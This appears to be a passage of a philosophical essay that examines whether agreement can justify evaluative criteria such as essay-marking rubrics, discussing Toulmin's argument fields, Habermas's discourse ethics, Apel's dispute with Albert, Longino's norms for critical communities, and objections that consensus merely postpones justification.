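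Pineau gives agreement a larger role than this. On his reading, the members of a field determine which warrants are acceptable there, and a claim is justified in the field only if the argument for it uses acceptable warrants. But he insists that justification in this sense is different from truth. In an example he takes from Hitchcock, a logic student in the 1920s argues that a certain set of axioms for arithmetic is incomplete because every consistent set is. The generalisation was correct, but nobody had yet proved it, so the argument would not have justified its conclusion to logicians of the time. Similarly, examiners' acceptance of clarity might entitle a teacher to mark by it without making it a sound criterion. The argumentation theorist Brant Burleson called the standards of a field "communally shared and tested", and for Toulmin the testing seems to matter more than the sharing.

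### The astrologer's good arguments

Godden (2009), in *The Epistemic Utility of Toulmin's Argument Fields*, argues that field-dependence leads to what the philosopher Paul Boghossian calls the doctrine of equal validity, the view that there are many different but equally valid ways of knowing the world.

1. The same argument can be good by one field's standards and bad by another's.
2. Every standard for judging arguments belongs to some field.
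3. Anyone who ranks the verdicts of two fields must therefore use the standards of some field, and people in another field may have standards that reverse the ranking.

Therefore, no field's verdicts are objectively better than another's.

Godden does not dispute the first premise as a description of what people in different fields accept, but he finds it intolerable to have to stop there. He asks whether we really want to say that an astrologer's prophecies rest on "astrologically good arguments and leave it at that".

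The conclusion goes beyond the premises. One verdict might be better than another even if nobody could prove it to both sides, and without a neutral standard nobody could show that the two were equally good either. The premises establish at most that people cannot compare the verdicts of different fields. This weaker conclusion does little to help Toulmin, because it still leaves the astrologer safe from outside criticism.

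A better reply is that fields can share a standard. Astrologers and weather forecasters both make predictions, and both know what counts as a failed prediction. If an astrologer predicts that a client will marry in June and the client doesn't, the astrologer has failed by a standard that nearly everyone uses. Pineau, who thinks Godden's charge succeeds, anticipates a reply of this kind. Toulmin and his co-authors on a later textbook held that rational people are open to argument and change their minds when they hear good reasons. Pineau answers that astrologers can claim to be just as open and say they haven't yet heard a good reason. They can say this, but it doesn't affect whether the client married in June.

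Astrologers could still deny that failed predictions count against astrology. Their critic then has to maintain that predictions should be judged by what happens, whatever astrologers think, and the authority of that standard does not come from astrology. Godden's charge therefore succeeds against the view that a field's acceptance makes its standards sound, but not against the view that sound standards differ between fields because their problems differ. His own example shows this. A chemical analysis of a rock sample may be precise enough for geologists but not for gemmologists, because geologists can tolerate a larger margin of error. Each field can explain its threshold by what it needs the analysis for, and people in the other field can understand that explanation.

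### Bermejo-Luque's defence and Godden's rejoinders

Bermejo-Luque tried to free Toulmin's model from relativism before Godden's paper appeared. She was responding mainly to Charles Willard, who welcomed the relativist reading and regarded a field's standards as conventions that nobody can justify further. Her solution is to deny that fields supply any standards for judging arguments.

She first observes that people can recognise an argument without knowing its field, because they only have to see that someone is offering a reason for a claim. She then reinterprets the warrant. In Harry's case it would be the particular statement "if Harry was born in Bermuda, then he is presumably a British subject", and the general rule about Bermuda would be a reason for believing that statement. On her view, an argument is good if its reason and its warrant are both true, or at least highly plausible.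 A field contributes a stock of propositions that its members count as true or false. Lay people may be unable to assess an argument about a genetic mutation and lung disease, but they have the same standard as physicians and lack only information, which they could acquire.

This proposal also bears on the regress. Bermejo-Luque holds that a warrant must be true but need not be justified, since demanding justification at the second level invites the same demand at the third and fourth. She in effect rejects premise 1 of the regress argument. The student's mark would then be justified as long as essays like hers deserve 58, even if the teacher could not defend the rubric. That may be right, but it leaves open whether such essays do deserve 58, which is what the student wanted to know.

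The proposal is hard to accept as an interpretation of Toulmin, because he wrote repeatedly that fields have their own standards. Pineau adds that a field which assigns truth-values to warrants is in effect supplying standards. He is right if a field's decision makes a warrant true. But if physicians discovered that the mutation leads to disease, they found a fact that holds for everybody. Bermejo-Luque allows for both cases, since she says that a field's truth-values can come from arguments or from stipulation, but her defence works only for truth-values that people can get wrong.

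Godden makes two replies. He first denies that the force of words like "impossible" is the same in every field. Theoretical physicists need not rule out something that is technically impossible. Kant argued that space could not possibly be non-Euclidean, but physicists rightly considered the idea anyway. Toulmin could answer that only a more specific term, such as "physically impossible", has the same force in every field. Godden says that every field then seems committed to the same criteria for that term too, so force and criteria either both vary or both stay the same.

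The first half of this rejoinder is weak, because Toulmin's pattern leaves blanks for what people must rule out and why. An engineer who calls a bridge design impossible is telling the builders to exclude it, and "impossible" keeps that force even though a physicist with a different question can ignore the advice. The second half is more convincing, but it counts against the relativist more than against Toulmin. If engineers and physicians both defer to physics about physical impossibility, the criteria depend on the kind of impossibility, not on who is speaking.

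The second rejoinder concerns the word "true". If its force varied between fields, a claim could be true in one field and its denial true in another without contradiction, and all facts would become relative. Godden infers that the force of "true" must be the same in every field, and that its criteria must therefore be the same too. The last step doesn't follow, because a historian and a chemist can mean the same thing by "true" while one consults archives and the other tests samples, which is the kind of difference Toulmin had in mind.

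But it does follow that meeting a field's standards can't be what makes a verdict true, and this weaker conclusion matters more for the question of consensus. Suppose the historian dates a letter to 1400 and the chemist finds that its ink was first made in 1900. Their verdicts conflict, so at least one of them is wrong, however well it meets the standards of its field. Meeting those standards can at best be evidence that a verdict is true, and the standards that serve as evidence can differ between fields.

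Godden would rather do without fields and judge warrants by how reliably they lead from true premises to true conclusions, allowing for the arguer's purposes. Weinstein (2009), in *Commentary on David Godden's "The Epistemic Utility of Toulmin's Argument Fields"*, replies that outside formal logic there is no general method for measuring this reliability. To assess a warrant in physical chemistry, people have to rely on the practices of physical chemists, which "have proved their worth over time". Weinstein is probably right about how people find out that a warrant is reliable, but this is compatible with Godden's view that reliability is objective. Neither view helps much with essay marking, where it is unclear what true conclusions a reliable criterion would lead to.

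### Fields without borders

The dispute may stem partly from an overly precise idea of what a field is. Toulmin never settled on a definition. In *The Uses of Argument* he distinguished fields first by the logical type of their data and conclusions, and later by the sort of problem they deal with. Other writers have identified fields with subject matters, audiences or, in Robert Rowland's case, shared purposes. Martínez García (2024), in *Toulmin's 'argument fields'*, finds that Toulmin's examples range from common sense to discussions about sport. She concludes that he used the term critically, to show that no single formal model can adequately represent every kind of reasoning, and never meant it as a technical one.

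She supports this by pointing to Toulmin's indifference to the debate over how to define fields. He did not mention it when he addressed a conference of argumentation scholars in 1992, though some of them had spent years on the problem. He also thought that *The Uses of Argument* owed much of its success to its everyday vocabulary. On her view, technical definitions have themselves encouraged the charge of relativism, because they turn fields into separate frameworks with no overlap, which makes it natural to wonder how anyone could judge one framework from inside another.

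This removes one route to relativism, because if fields overlap, the astrologer cannot escape criticism just by belonging to a different one. But Godden's charge applies wherever two groups have conflicting standards and no better reason for either standard than that the group accepts it, even if the boundaries between fields aren't sharp. Martínez García presents her reading as a first step towards deciding whether Toulmin was a relativist.

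Because fields overlap, the standards of more than one may also apply to the same case. Hitchcock and Verheij describe G. Thomas Goodnight's proposal to add a step to Toulmin's model, in which the arguer justifies choosing one field's backing over another's. Goodnight has in mind decisions about risk, where several kinds of reasons are relevant and don't all support the same choice. Similarly, a literary critic may find an essay dull, while an employer who needs clear reports finds it excellent. Each may have learned a great deal from experience about the kind of writing they need, but they can't determine from that experience whose standards the school should use.

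## Burleson and Habermas: agreement reached in open argument

When experience supports rival standards, people can still argue about which to adopt. In *On the Foundations of Rationality* (1979), Brant Burleson, an American scholar of communication, claimed that Toulmin had not adequately grounded his principles of rationality. Burleson thought that the rules of argument about standards could provide this grounding, and that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had provided it through his analysis of communication.

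Burleson agreed with much of what Toulmin said. He called Toulmin's criticisms of absolutism and relativism well argued, and recommended his critique of Kuhn to colleagues. But he pointed out that Toulmin rejected everything a priori, meaning everything that people supposedly know independently of experience. That included formal logic and the universal structures of thought proposed by Kant, the psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky. This makes it difficult for Toulmin to justify his claim that people should revise their standards in the light of experience. If someone who would rather keep to tradition asks why they should, Toulmin can hardly appeal to experience, because they are questioning whether experience should guide their standards at all.

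Habermas (1929–2026) was perhaps best known for the idea of a "public sphere", which NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026) describes as a space for public discussion beyond the state's control. He looked for universal principles in speech. He argued that everyone who talks to other people relies on certain assumptions, and that people who give each other reasons rely on further ones. If so, the agreement that justifies a criterion could be the one people would reach by following rules that none of them can consistently reject, rather than whatever a community happens to accept.

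### From conversation to discourse

In the 1970s work that Burleson drew on, Habermas held that a speaker who tells someone something raises four validity claims. She implies that her words are comprehensible, that what she says is true, that she is right to say it under the norms that apply, and that she sincerely means it. Habermas uses "validity" broadly. As William Rehg explains in *Assessing the Cogency of Arguments* (2005), a validity claim is any claim that people can criticise and defend.

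Suppose a teacher tells a pupil during an exam, "Your essay needs a clearer thesis." The pupil can reply that he doesn't know what a thesis is, that the essay already has a clear one, that teachers may not give advice during exams, or that she is only saying it to excuse the low mark she plans to give. Each reply challenges a different one of the four claims.

Burleson thought the list was not arbitrary, because Habermas had based it on an analysis of speech situations. Habermas later dropped comprehensibility and kept the other three. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Jürgen Habermas*, Rees and Finlayson (2023) doubt that he ever showed that there are exactly three. They mention Dorschel's objection that a hearer can also reject an utterance for its volume or style. For evaluative criteria, though, the exact number matters less than the speaker's guarantee, made with each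 claim, that she will give reasons for what she says if someone asks.

Some challenges can be met without argument. A speaker can rephrase what her hearer didn't understand, and people judge her sincerity mainly by what she does, so parents may well doubt a son who says he loves them but ignores them. Challenges to truth and rightness call for what Habermas termed discourse, in which people stop taking the disputed claim for granted and exchange reasons to try to convince everyone. A student who asks why a clear thesis should count for more than originality has moved from talking about her essay to discourse about the rubric.

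### The ideal speech situation

People can reach agreement without settling anything by reasons. Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics with Habermas, gives the example of a mafia in his essay for Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990). Its rival parties can find a common higher goal, such as an undisturbed drugs trade, and negotiate rules that serve it. Each will break the rules when he can gain by it and go unpunished, and the deal harms people they never consulted. Teachers and universities could make a similar deal over a rubric that is quick to mark with and convenient for admissions but harms pupils.

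Habermas therefore described an ideal speech situation, in which only reasons could bring about agreement. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Jürgen Habermas*, gives the four conditions he came to regard as most important.

1. Everyone who could make a relevant contribution may take part.
2. All participants have an equal voice.
3. They are free to say honestly what they think, without deceiving others or themselves.
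4. Nothing in the process or its procedures coerces them.

Under these conditions, people would yield only to what Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument". Early on, he argued that a claim is valid if everyone would agree to it after discussing it this way for long enough.

Habermas spelled out the thesis for norms of action in two principles. According to the discourse principle, (D), a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Under the principle of universalisation, (U), a moral norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable consequences of its general observance for each person's interests and values. The mafia's rules fail both tests, because the victims of the drugs trade could not be expected to accept them.

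No actual discussion fully meets the four conditions. Burleson noted that Habermas himself admitted participants have limited time and psychological endurance, and NPR mentions the frequent criticism that his idealised theory ignores imbalances of power. Habermas eventually stopped using the phrase "ideal speech situation" because it suggested a state that real discussions ought to approximate. He came to describe the conditions as assumptions that people have to make if they take the result of a discussion seriously, and have to withdraw when they find evidence against them.

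The conditions are then presumed to hold until there is evidence that they don't. An examiners' board can never certify that every pupil spoke freely about the rubric, but if it discovers that pupils who complained got lower marks, it has a reason to reopen the question. This makes the theory usable, but it also makes an actual consensus only provisional evidence of what people would agree on under ideal conditions.

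### Why nobody can argue against the rules

Habermas still had to explain why anyone should accept these conditions, and he relied on the idea of a performative contradiction, a statement that conflicts with the act of asserting it. The standard example is G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true together, since people are often wrong about the weather, but nobody can sincerely assert the whole sentence. Kettner's *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* defines the contradiction as one between what a speaker claims and something she must presuppose for her claim to count as a valid act of claiming.

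Habermas applied the idea to a set of rules borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Under these rules, anyone able to speak and act may take part in a discussion, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop others from doing so.

1. Anyone who argues for a claim offers reasons in order to convince others of it.
2. Offering reasons in order to convince others presupposes that they may question the claim and are free to reject it.
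3. Someone who argues that others should not have this freedom therefore denies what she presupposes by arguing.

Therefore, nobody can argue against this freedom without a performative contradiction.

The argument is supposed to end the regress in which the teacher has to produce another criterion whenever the student challenges one. If the student asks why she should accept the rules of open discussion, she is asking for a reason that could convince her, so she already relies on those rules. Sextus had complained that when one person stops at an assumption, others have an equal right to assume the opposite. Here nobody can defend the opposite, because defending it would also rely on the rules. The rubric would then be sound if everyone would accept it in a discussion that followed them.

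Premise 2 is plausible if "others" means the people whom the speaker is trying to convince. A teacher who wants to persuade her colleagues has to let them disagree, but she need not presuppose that pupils may join the discussion. To reach Alexy's first rule, Habermas also needs the claim that anyone who calls something true or right is addressing everybody. He defends this claim for truth by arguing that the objective world is the same for all, and for moral rightness by arguing that moral norms hold for all. But someone who recommends clarity in essays may be addressing a much smaller audience.

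Burleson's version faces a related difficulty, which he partly acknowledged. Daniel O'Keefe had distinguished the arguments people make from the arguments people have, and counted any extended, open disagreement as the second kind. Burleson counted people as having an argument only if they exchange reasons and are sincerely committed to resolving their dispute on the merits. He admitted that this was narrower than the ordinary sense of the word, but thought it more useful for a theory of rationality. Everyone who argues in his sense accepts some of Habermas's conditions, but only because he doesn't count anyone else as arguing. Two parents who quarrel over a child's mark, each determined not to budge, aren't arguing in his sense, so they don't contradict themselves by ignoring those conditions.

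### Albert's dispute with Apel

The German philosopher Hans Albert denied that any such stopping place could be final. In *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968), he argued that anyone who demands a justification for everything has to choose between an infinite regress, a circle and an arbitrary stop. He called this restatement of the sceptics' argument the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. As a follower of Karl Popper, Albert recommended giving up the search for foundations that are certain and keeping every claim open to criticism.

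Apel replied that the trilemma arises only for people who think that justifying a claim means deducing it from another. He argued that people cannot dispute the basic rules of argument without contradicting themselves, and cannot deduce them without circularity, because anyone who offers a deduction in a discussion is already relying on them. He took these two features together to be the mark of an ultimate justification. Against Albert, he added that critics rely on the rules of argument as much as anyone else does, so they cannot treat those rules as one more hypothesis to criticise.

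Albert answered in a short 1975 book whose German title means "transcendental reveries". He regarded Apel's foundation as another arbitrary stopping point, which Apel had merely declared to be beyond doubt. Albert thought that an account of what people presuppose when they argue is itself a theory and may be wrong.

Apel is right that nobody can give reasons for never giving reasons. But Albert is right that this doesn't justify Apel's or anybody else's list of rules. The more demanding a rule is, the less plausible it is that people contradict themselves by rejecting it. A teacher who argues that five-year-olds should have no say in how schools mark essays may be mistaken, but her mistake is not like that of someone who argues against all argument.

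Even if the list were correct, showing that people can't avoid a rule wouldn't show that the rule is sound. Chess players can't avoid moving their bishops diagonally, but this doesn't make diagonal moves correct in any wider sense. Habermas would reply that people can give up chess but not language, since modern societies have nothing that could replace language in coordinating people's actions. That is a real difference, but a rule people can't give up could still be unsound, just as their memories might be unreliable even if they couldn't help trusting them. Barry Stroud raised this objection in 1968 against arguments from what thought or language presupposes, pointing out that they may show that we have to believe something but not that it is true.

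Habermas conceded much of this. As Rees and Finlayson explain, he held that the test of performative contradiction identifies the rules of discourse but does not justify them, and he treated his own reconstruction of the rules as open to correction. Rapic (2019), in *Normativität und Geschichte*, says that Habermas considered Apel's ultimate justification impossible. By conceding this, Habermas avoids Albert's criticism but gives up something Burleson seems to have wanted. The subtitle of Burleson's article refers to "the a Priori of Reason", and a fallible reconstruction of how people argue is not obviously a priori. Burleson wrote four years before the essay in which Habermas made the concession, so he could not have known about it.

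Habermas also accepted that no substantive moral norms follow directly from the rules, which apply to people only while they are arguing. A head teacher can let all her staff speak freely at a meeting and then decide by herself. She may be treating them badly, but she has not denied anything she had to presuppose during the meeting.

### What makes an argument better

The phrase "the better argument" suggests that some arguments are better before anybody agrees with them. Habermas accepted that people need standards to identify them. According to Rehg, he assessed arguments at three levels. The logical level concerns the reasons and conclusions themselves, and its standards include avoiding contradiction and using words consistently. The dialectical level concerns the contest between supporters and opponents of a claim, who have to stay relevant and answer objections. At the third level,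 which Habermas called rhetorical, people try to win the agreement of a universal audience. The conditions of the ideal speech situation belong to this level. Habermas thought none of the three levels was enough on its own.

Some of these standards have the same kind of support as the rules of discourse. It is hard to see how people could argue at all if they let contradictions stand. But such standards are too general to settle most disputes about criteria. Suppose one examiner defends clarity by saying that readers remember clear essays better, and another objects that essays aren't meant to be memorable. Both are consistent, stay on the subject, and answer each other. Their colleagues can't judge which argument is better without a view about what essays are for, which the rules of discourse don't provide.

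Habermas addressed this in *Wahrheitstheorien* ("Theories of Truth"), his main essay on the subject, which was written in 1972 and uses Toulmin's model of argument. *A Discussion Of Habermas' Reading And Use Of Toulmin's Model Of Argumentation* (Létourneau, 2006) examines how he uses it. Habermas held that an argument gets its power to produce consensus from the step between backing and warrant. In empirical arguments, induction justifies the step from observed cases to a general law. In moral arguments, universalisation justifies the step from a norm's effects on needs that everyone recognises to the norm itself.

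Létourneau considers qualifiers and rebuttals essential to Toulmin's model and objects that Habermas left them out. Toulmin allowed conclusions such as that a Swede is "almost certainly" not a Catholic, whereas Habermas wanted claims that a discussion could either vindicate or reject. This matters for evaluative criteria because most, like the demand for a clear thesis, hold only in general. Habermas later acknowledged that people also have to discuss how a general norm applies to a particular case, which partly restores the rebuttals.

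Habermas also tried to answer the charge that his theory was circular. If people may rely on a consensus only when it meets certain conditions, those conditions can't get their authority from a consensus too. He replied by pointing to formal properties of discussion, such as equal chances to speak, which people can identify without first agreeing on a conclusion. The reply works for the conditions of discussion, but not for standards of relevance and evidence. If all participants share the prejudice that long words show intelligence, they can meet the four conditions and still find the wrong arguments convincing. An outsider might correct them, which is a good reason to invite outsiders, but she would need a better standard from somewhere other than the rules.

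### What open discussion can select

Universalisation (U) is a more substantial standard than the rules of discourse, so it matters whether Habermas could derive it from them. In 1983 he proposed to deduce (U) from those rules and a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm. According to Rees and Finlayson, none of his critics and hardly any of his followers think the deduction works. Habermas gradually retreated from it and came to present (U) as a provisional hypothesis, supported by how well it explains the moral point of view.

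The older encyclopedia entry gives a more hopeful view, suggesting that a deduction could succeed with three assumptions: an account of what people have to presuppose in discussing norms, an account of what an unconditional obligation is, and (D) itself. But (D) already makes the validity of a norm depend on everyone's possible agreement. Someone who doubts that agreement can justify criteria would not grant (D), so even a valid deduction would not give her a reason to change her mind.

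People who do accept (U) could use it to reject some criteria. A rubric that rewarded expensive schooling would foreseeably harm poorer pupils, who would have no reason to accept it if a fairer one were available. But people probably could not use (U) to choose between clarity and originality. Pupils who write plainly may prefer clarity and imaginative pupils may prefer originality, but both groups could accept a rubric that gave some weight to each. Open discussion seems better for exposing a rubric that serves only a few people than for discovering which qualities make an essay good.

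The procedure may also fail to reach a verdict. Habermas insisted that people must test moral norms in real discussions, not just imagine what others would say. Since real discussions never include everyone, the older entry concludes that many moral rules can be only partly justified. The arguments for them do not conclusively convince everyone, but nobody has conclusively defeated those arguments either. If an examiners' board adopted a rubric on such grounds, the rubric would have some claim to legitimacy, but its critics would still be entitled to think it unsound.

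### Truth, rightness and value

Habermas at first applied his account of agreement to truth as well as to morality. He wrote in 1971 that the truth condition of propositions is "the potential assent of all others". But people can discuss a question under excellent conditions and still be wrong. The fairest discussion in ancient Rome might have ended in agreement that bad air causes malaria. Someone could reply that an ideal discussion would continue until it had all the evidence. But then the agreement would be reliable because of the evidence about mosquitoes, and the claim that mosquitoes spread malaria was true before anyone had thought of it.

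Habermas soon saw the difficulties, and never allowed *Wahrheitstheorien* to appear in English. Burleson had relied on this essay, citing an unpublished translation, so he recommended as a foundation for rationality a theory that Habermas himself partly abandoned. In Habermas's later view, the objective world makes a statement true. A good discussion helps people find out whether the statement is true but does not make it true. Létourneau reads the later book *Truth and Justification* as still defending a consensus theory of truth, but that reading is difficult to reconcile with Habermas's claim that truth depends on how things are.

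Habermas did not make the same change for morality. He thought moral claims had no mind-independent moral world to describe, and he continued to define moral rightness as what everyone would agree to under ideal conditions. He therefore treated agreement as evidence of truth, but as what makes something morally right. To explain how rightness could still be objective, he called it analogous to truth. Rees and Finlayson complain that he never said how the two are analogous. Without knowing this, it is hard to assess the claim that agreement makes something right, especially since the participants need reasons for agreeing.

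Evaluative criteria do not belong clearly to either kind of claim. If a board defends clarity by saying that clear writers do better at university, it makes a claim about the world, and on the later view the whole board could be wrong. If it says that marking for clarity treats all pupils fairly, it makes a claim about rightness, and everyone's agreement under ideal conditions would vindicate that claim. But the board may mean only that clear essays are better. Habermas treated claims about what is good or valuable as a separate kind. He held that reasons for a view of the good life depend on the history, traditions and values of the people concerned, and he did not expect such reasons to convince everybody.

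A claim about essays seems closer to a claim about the good life than to a prohibition on cruelty. A school that values disciplined exposition and one that values experiment could each have good reasons that would not persuade the other. If so, Habermas's theory does not guarantee that open discussion would lead both schools to the same criteria, even under ideal conditions. His strongest claims for consensus concern norms for how people treat one another, so they bear more directly on whether the pupils had a say in the rubric than on what the rubric should reward.

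### Longino's norms for a critical community

Habermas never worked out in detail how his theory applies to science. The older encyclopedia entry lists questions he left open, including what peer review and research funding contribute to the quality of scientific arguments. Another is whether scientists can address a universal audience when only a small group of trained experts can investigate subatomic particles. The American philosopher of science Helen Longino said more about scientific institutions. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she proposed four norms for a community whose members can criticise one another effectively.

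The community must have recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences that publish objections as well as results. Its members' views must change over time in response to criticism. Members must share public standards that critics can appeal to. They must also treat one another as equals in intellectual authority, so that a view doesn't prevail because its supporters have more power. Longino called this equality "tempered", because a community may still take account of differences in knowledge and ability.

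These norms are less demanding than Habermas's four conditions, and it is easier to check whether a community meets them. We can find out whether a journal prints replies, for example, but we cannot establish that all participants in a discussion are free from self-deception. An examiners' board could publish its rubric, accept written objections from teachers and pupils, report each year what it had changed in response, and stop giving the chair's opinion extra weight. A board that did this would have a better claim to be learning from criticism than one that only recorded a unanimous vote.

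Longino's third norm also makes explicit a requirement that is easy to overlook in Habermas, which is that critics need shared standards from the start. An objection that appeals to no standard the community accepts gives its members no reason to change their minds. Longino therefore did not try to derive a community's standards from the rules of discussion. Members can revise one standard by relying on others that they hold fixed for the time being. For example, a board that doubted the value of clarity could look at how well its pupils wrote two years later, and in another year it could question that measure.

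## The objection that consensus only postpones the question

When a board revises one standard while holding the others fixed, as Longino allows, it relies on its members' agreement about the others. If a pupil asks why the fixed standards are sound, the board can say only that its members share them. The deferral objection is that this reply only postpones the pupil's question.

Edwin Black raised the same objection to appeals to a single authority, Aristotle. When Black published *Rhetorical Criticism* in 1965, many American critics of speeches still worked with standards derived from Aristotle. A critic can give any good reasons Aristotle had for a standard without naming him, and his name can't make up for a lack of them. The complaint applies equally to the colleagues on whom Baird and Thonssen told critics they could rely, because a critic can't learn what is good about a standard by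 counting the people who endorse it.

### Bermejo-Luque on lists of criteria

Bermejo-Luque (2016) argues in *What Should a Normative Theory of Argumentation Look Like?* that most theorists of argument name a goal, such as knowledge or the resolution of disputes, and then list criteria for arguments that achieve it. She asks what justifies these criteria. Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, she finds only the three unsatisfactory options that sceptics describe: theorists can refuse to justify the criteria, appeal to further criteria without end, or appeal to the criteria themselves. She adds that aiming at consensus instead of knowledge doesn't avoid the problem, because consensus would be "just a further criterion" for calling a conclusion justified.

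One of her examples is pragma-dialectics, a theory that the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed. They hold that people argue well when they follow certain rules for resolving a difference of opinion "on the merits". They defend these rules as effective and as acceptable to the people who use them. Bermejo-Luque objects that they never explain what "on the merits" means. She also asks why someone who argues for a different purpose should have to pursue theirs. Popa (2016), in *Criticism without Fundamental Principles*, argues that the theory is circular. Its proponents equate resolving a dispute on the merits with resolving it reasonably, and by "reasonably" they mean according to their rules, so the rules meet the standard by definition.

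Zarefsky (2016), in his *Commentary* on Bermejo-Luque's paper, replies that the regress threatens only people who stand outside a theory. Those who work within it share an understanding of what argument is for, and they can end the regress there. Similarly, he argues, someone who accepts the practice of promising won't ask why one should keep promises, because keeping them is what promising involves. Zarefsky admits that people who share no such understanding may face an endless regress, unless they come to see their situation differently and find common ground.

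He is right that examiners who all want to identify pupils ready for university need not keep debating that aim. But the student who asked about her 58 is not on the board and may not share its aim. A practice can also be bad even if those who accept it treat its rules as beyond question. A gentleman who asked why he had to accept a challenge to a duel might have been told that this was simply what honour meant. That answer would have described honour correctly, but it would have been a poor reason to risk his life.

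The deferral objection is easier to assess as four separate arguments. They concern why people agree, what status the advice to follow an agreement has, who belongs to the group, and whether the group could be wrong.

### Agreeing for reasons or without them

One argument is a dilemma similar to the one Socrates posed for Euthyphro.

1. People who agree on a criterion either have good reasons for adopting it or lack them.
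2. If they have good reasons, those reasons justify the criterion and the agreement adds nothing.
3. If they lack good reasons, the agreement is arbitrary and justifies nothing.

Therefore, agreement never justifies a criterion.

A case in Aikin's *Three Objections to the Epistemic Theory of Argument Rebutted* (2008) illustrates premise 2. Some gamblers commit the gambler's fallacy by thinking that a run of losses makes a win more likely on the next fair spin. Huss, who defends a consensus theory of argument, points out that merely telling them to stop may not persuade them. He thinks they will stop if they come together as people seeking the truth and agree that the inference is unreliable. Aikin replies that the gamblers then agree because they have seen what is wrong with the inference. If they had wanted only to agree with each other, its unreliability would have made no difference. Their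 agreement may explain why they change their behaviour, but they ought to change it because earlier spins don't affect later ones.

The best reply to the dilemma is to reject premise 3, which is false because reasons can support having a shared standard without determining which one. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, for example, but either side would do. Examiners likewise need a common pass mark, even if any mark between 55 and 60 would be reasonable. A board's choice of 60 is arbitrary within that range, but it gives examiners a reason to use 60 afterwards, because pupils deserve the same treatment whoever marks their essays.

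Premise 2 also goes too far. A mathematician's proof justifies her theorem, but when colleagues check the proof and agree that it contains no mistake, she has more reason to trust that it is correct.

Neither reply supports the claim that agreement can make clarity a sound criterion for essays. Together, they show only that agreement can settle a choice between equally good options and provide evidence of reasons that people have found.

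### Following the community as a criterion

"Use whatever criteria the community accepts" is itself a criterion for choosing other criteria, so its defenders must say why it is sound. If they answer that the community accepts it, their reasoning is circular, like that of a board that votes to make its own votes authoritative. If they give some other reason, then at least one criterion is sound for a reason other than agreement.

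The community may also reject this advice. If every critic of speeches agreed with Black that shared endorsement doesn't justify a standard, anyone who followed the community would have to stop treating its agreement as a justification.

Defenders of consensus can reply that other basic criteria have the same difficulty. People who trust their senses can check one observation only by making others, and people who trust logic use it to defend logic. If this circularity discredits agreement, it seems to discredit perception and logic too, and few critics of consensus want that. This is a good reply, but it shows only that agreement is no worse than other basic criteria in this respect. It gives no reason to prefer agreement to, say, a rubric's record of identifying good writers.

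A more radical reply is that people don't need criteria for their criteria. Aikin quotes Levi, who calls the need for criteria logic's "article of faith" and argues that whoever demands them must also demand criteria for the criteria. On this view, following the community is just something people do, as children pick up grammar without adopting a rule to speak like their parents. Aikin objects that Levi's argument is self-defeating, because Levi faults logicians for believing something without grounds while denying that such grounds are needed.

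Levi could answer that he is only holding logicians to their own demand. But the comparison with grammar is of limited use to anyone defending a criterion. It explains how people come to have their criteria, which is Pedersen's problem of origin, and doesn't address his problem of appropriateness.

### Whose agreement counts

Every consensus is among the members of some group, and somebody has to decide who belongs to it. If only competent people count, whoever selects them needs a standard of competence. The members can't supply this standard by agreeing on it, because until someone has applied it, nobody knows who the members are. A group could even guarantee its own unanimity by treating every objection as proof of incompetence, as an examiners' board would if it removed anyone who doubted the rubric.

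The best reply is to drop the test of competence and include everyone who has a stake in the matter or disagrees. Aikin describes several philosophers of rhetoric who tend toward this view. Henry Johnstone thought that who deserves an argument is really a moral question. James Crosswhite points out that when arguers claim to address everybody, critics can object that they have left certain groups out. Pupils could raise this objection against a board that called its rubric fair to all without consulting them.

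Including everyone gives the result a better claim to legitimacy but may make it worse evidence. Condorcet warned that consulting more people makes the majority less reliable if most of them are more likely to be wrong than right. If the board wanted to use the agreement as evidence, it would again need to know who is competent.

Zarefsky tries to combine openness with quality by requiring an argument to satisfy both its actual audience and a critic who represents an imagined audience of reasonable people, free of bias, prejudice and self-interest. The critic can then reject a fallacy that the actual audience accepts. But Zarefsky uses "reasonable" and "free of bias" to select the imagined audience, so that audience's agreement can't determine what those terms mean. The critic also checks whether arguments of the same type have usually turned out to be free of flaws. This check is sensible,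 but it depends on the record of those arguments, not on who accepts them.

### Being wrong until one wins

If acceptance makes a criterion sound, someone who rejects an accepted criterion is mistaken until enough people change their minds. She then becomes right without having improved her argument.

Historians of his field often credit Black's 1965 book with ending the dominance of Aristotelian standards. If the critics' agreement had made those standards sound, Black was wrong when he wrote the book, and his colleagues later made him right by accepting arguments that had been bad until then. This is odd, because they presumably thought he had shown them something about speeches that was already true.

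This consequence is sometimes harmless. A child who insists that common letters should score highest in the family's word game is wrong about the rules until the others give in. The consequence is strange, however, when the dissenter is claiming that the accepted criterion is bad for its purpose.

A defender of consensus can reply that communities accept many standards, so a dissenter can use some to criticize others. Popa bases a theory of criticism on this idea. He regards all ideals of good argument as traditions of equal value, and he wants critics to look for anomalies within a tradition rather than judge it by the standards of another. For example, pragma-dialectics has one rule against preventing others from advancing a standpoint and another against misrepresenting an opponent's views. If one speaker is about to misrepresent another, stopping him breaks the first rule, and letting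 him go on allows a breach of the second.

According to Popa, a critic succeeds only if members of the tradition accept that the anomaly is real and worth pursuing. This seems to confuse being right with being believed. The two rules conflict in such a case whether or not any pragma-dialectician admits it, so the critic is right even before others accept her criticism. The reply therefore allows that a community can be wrong, but only by being inconsistent. If examiners valued expensive schooling in every part of their work, an internal critic might find no inconsistency. The reply also gives the community no way to decide which rule to give up.

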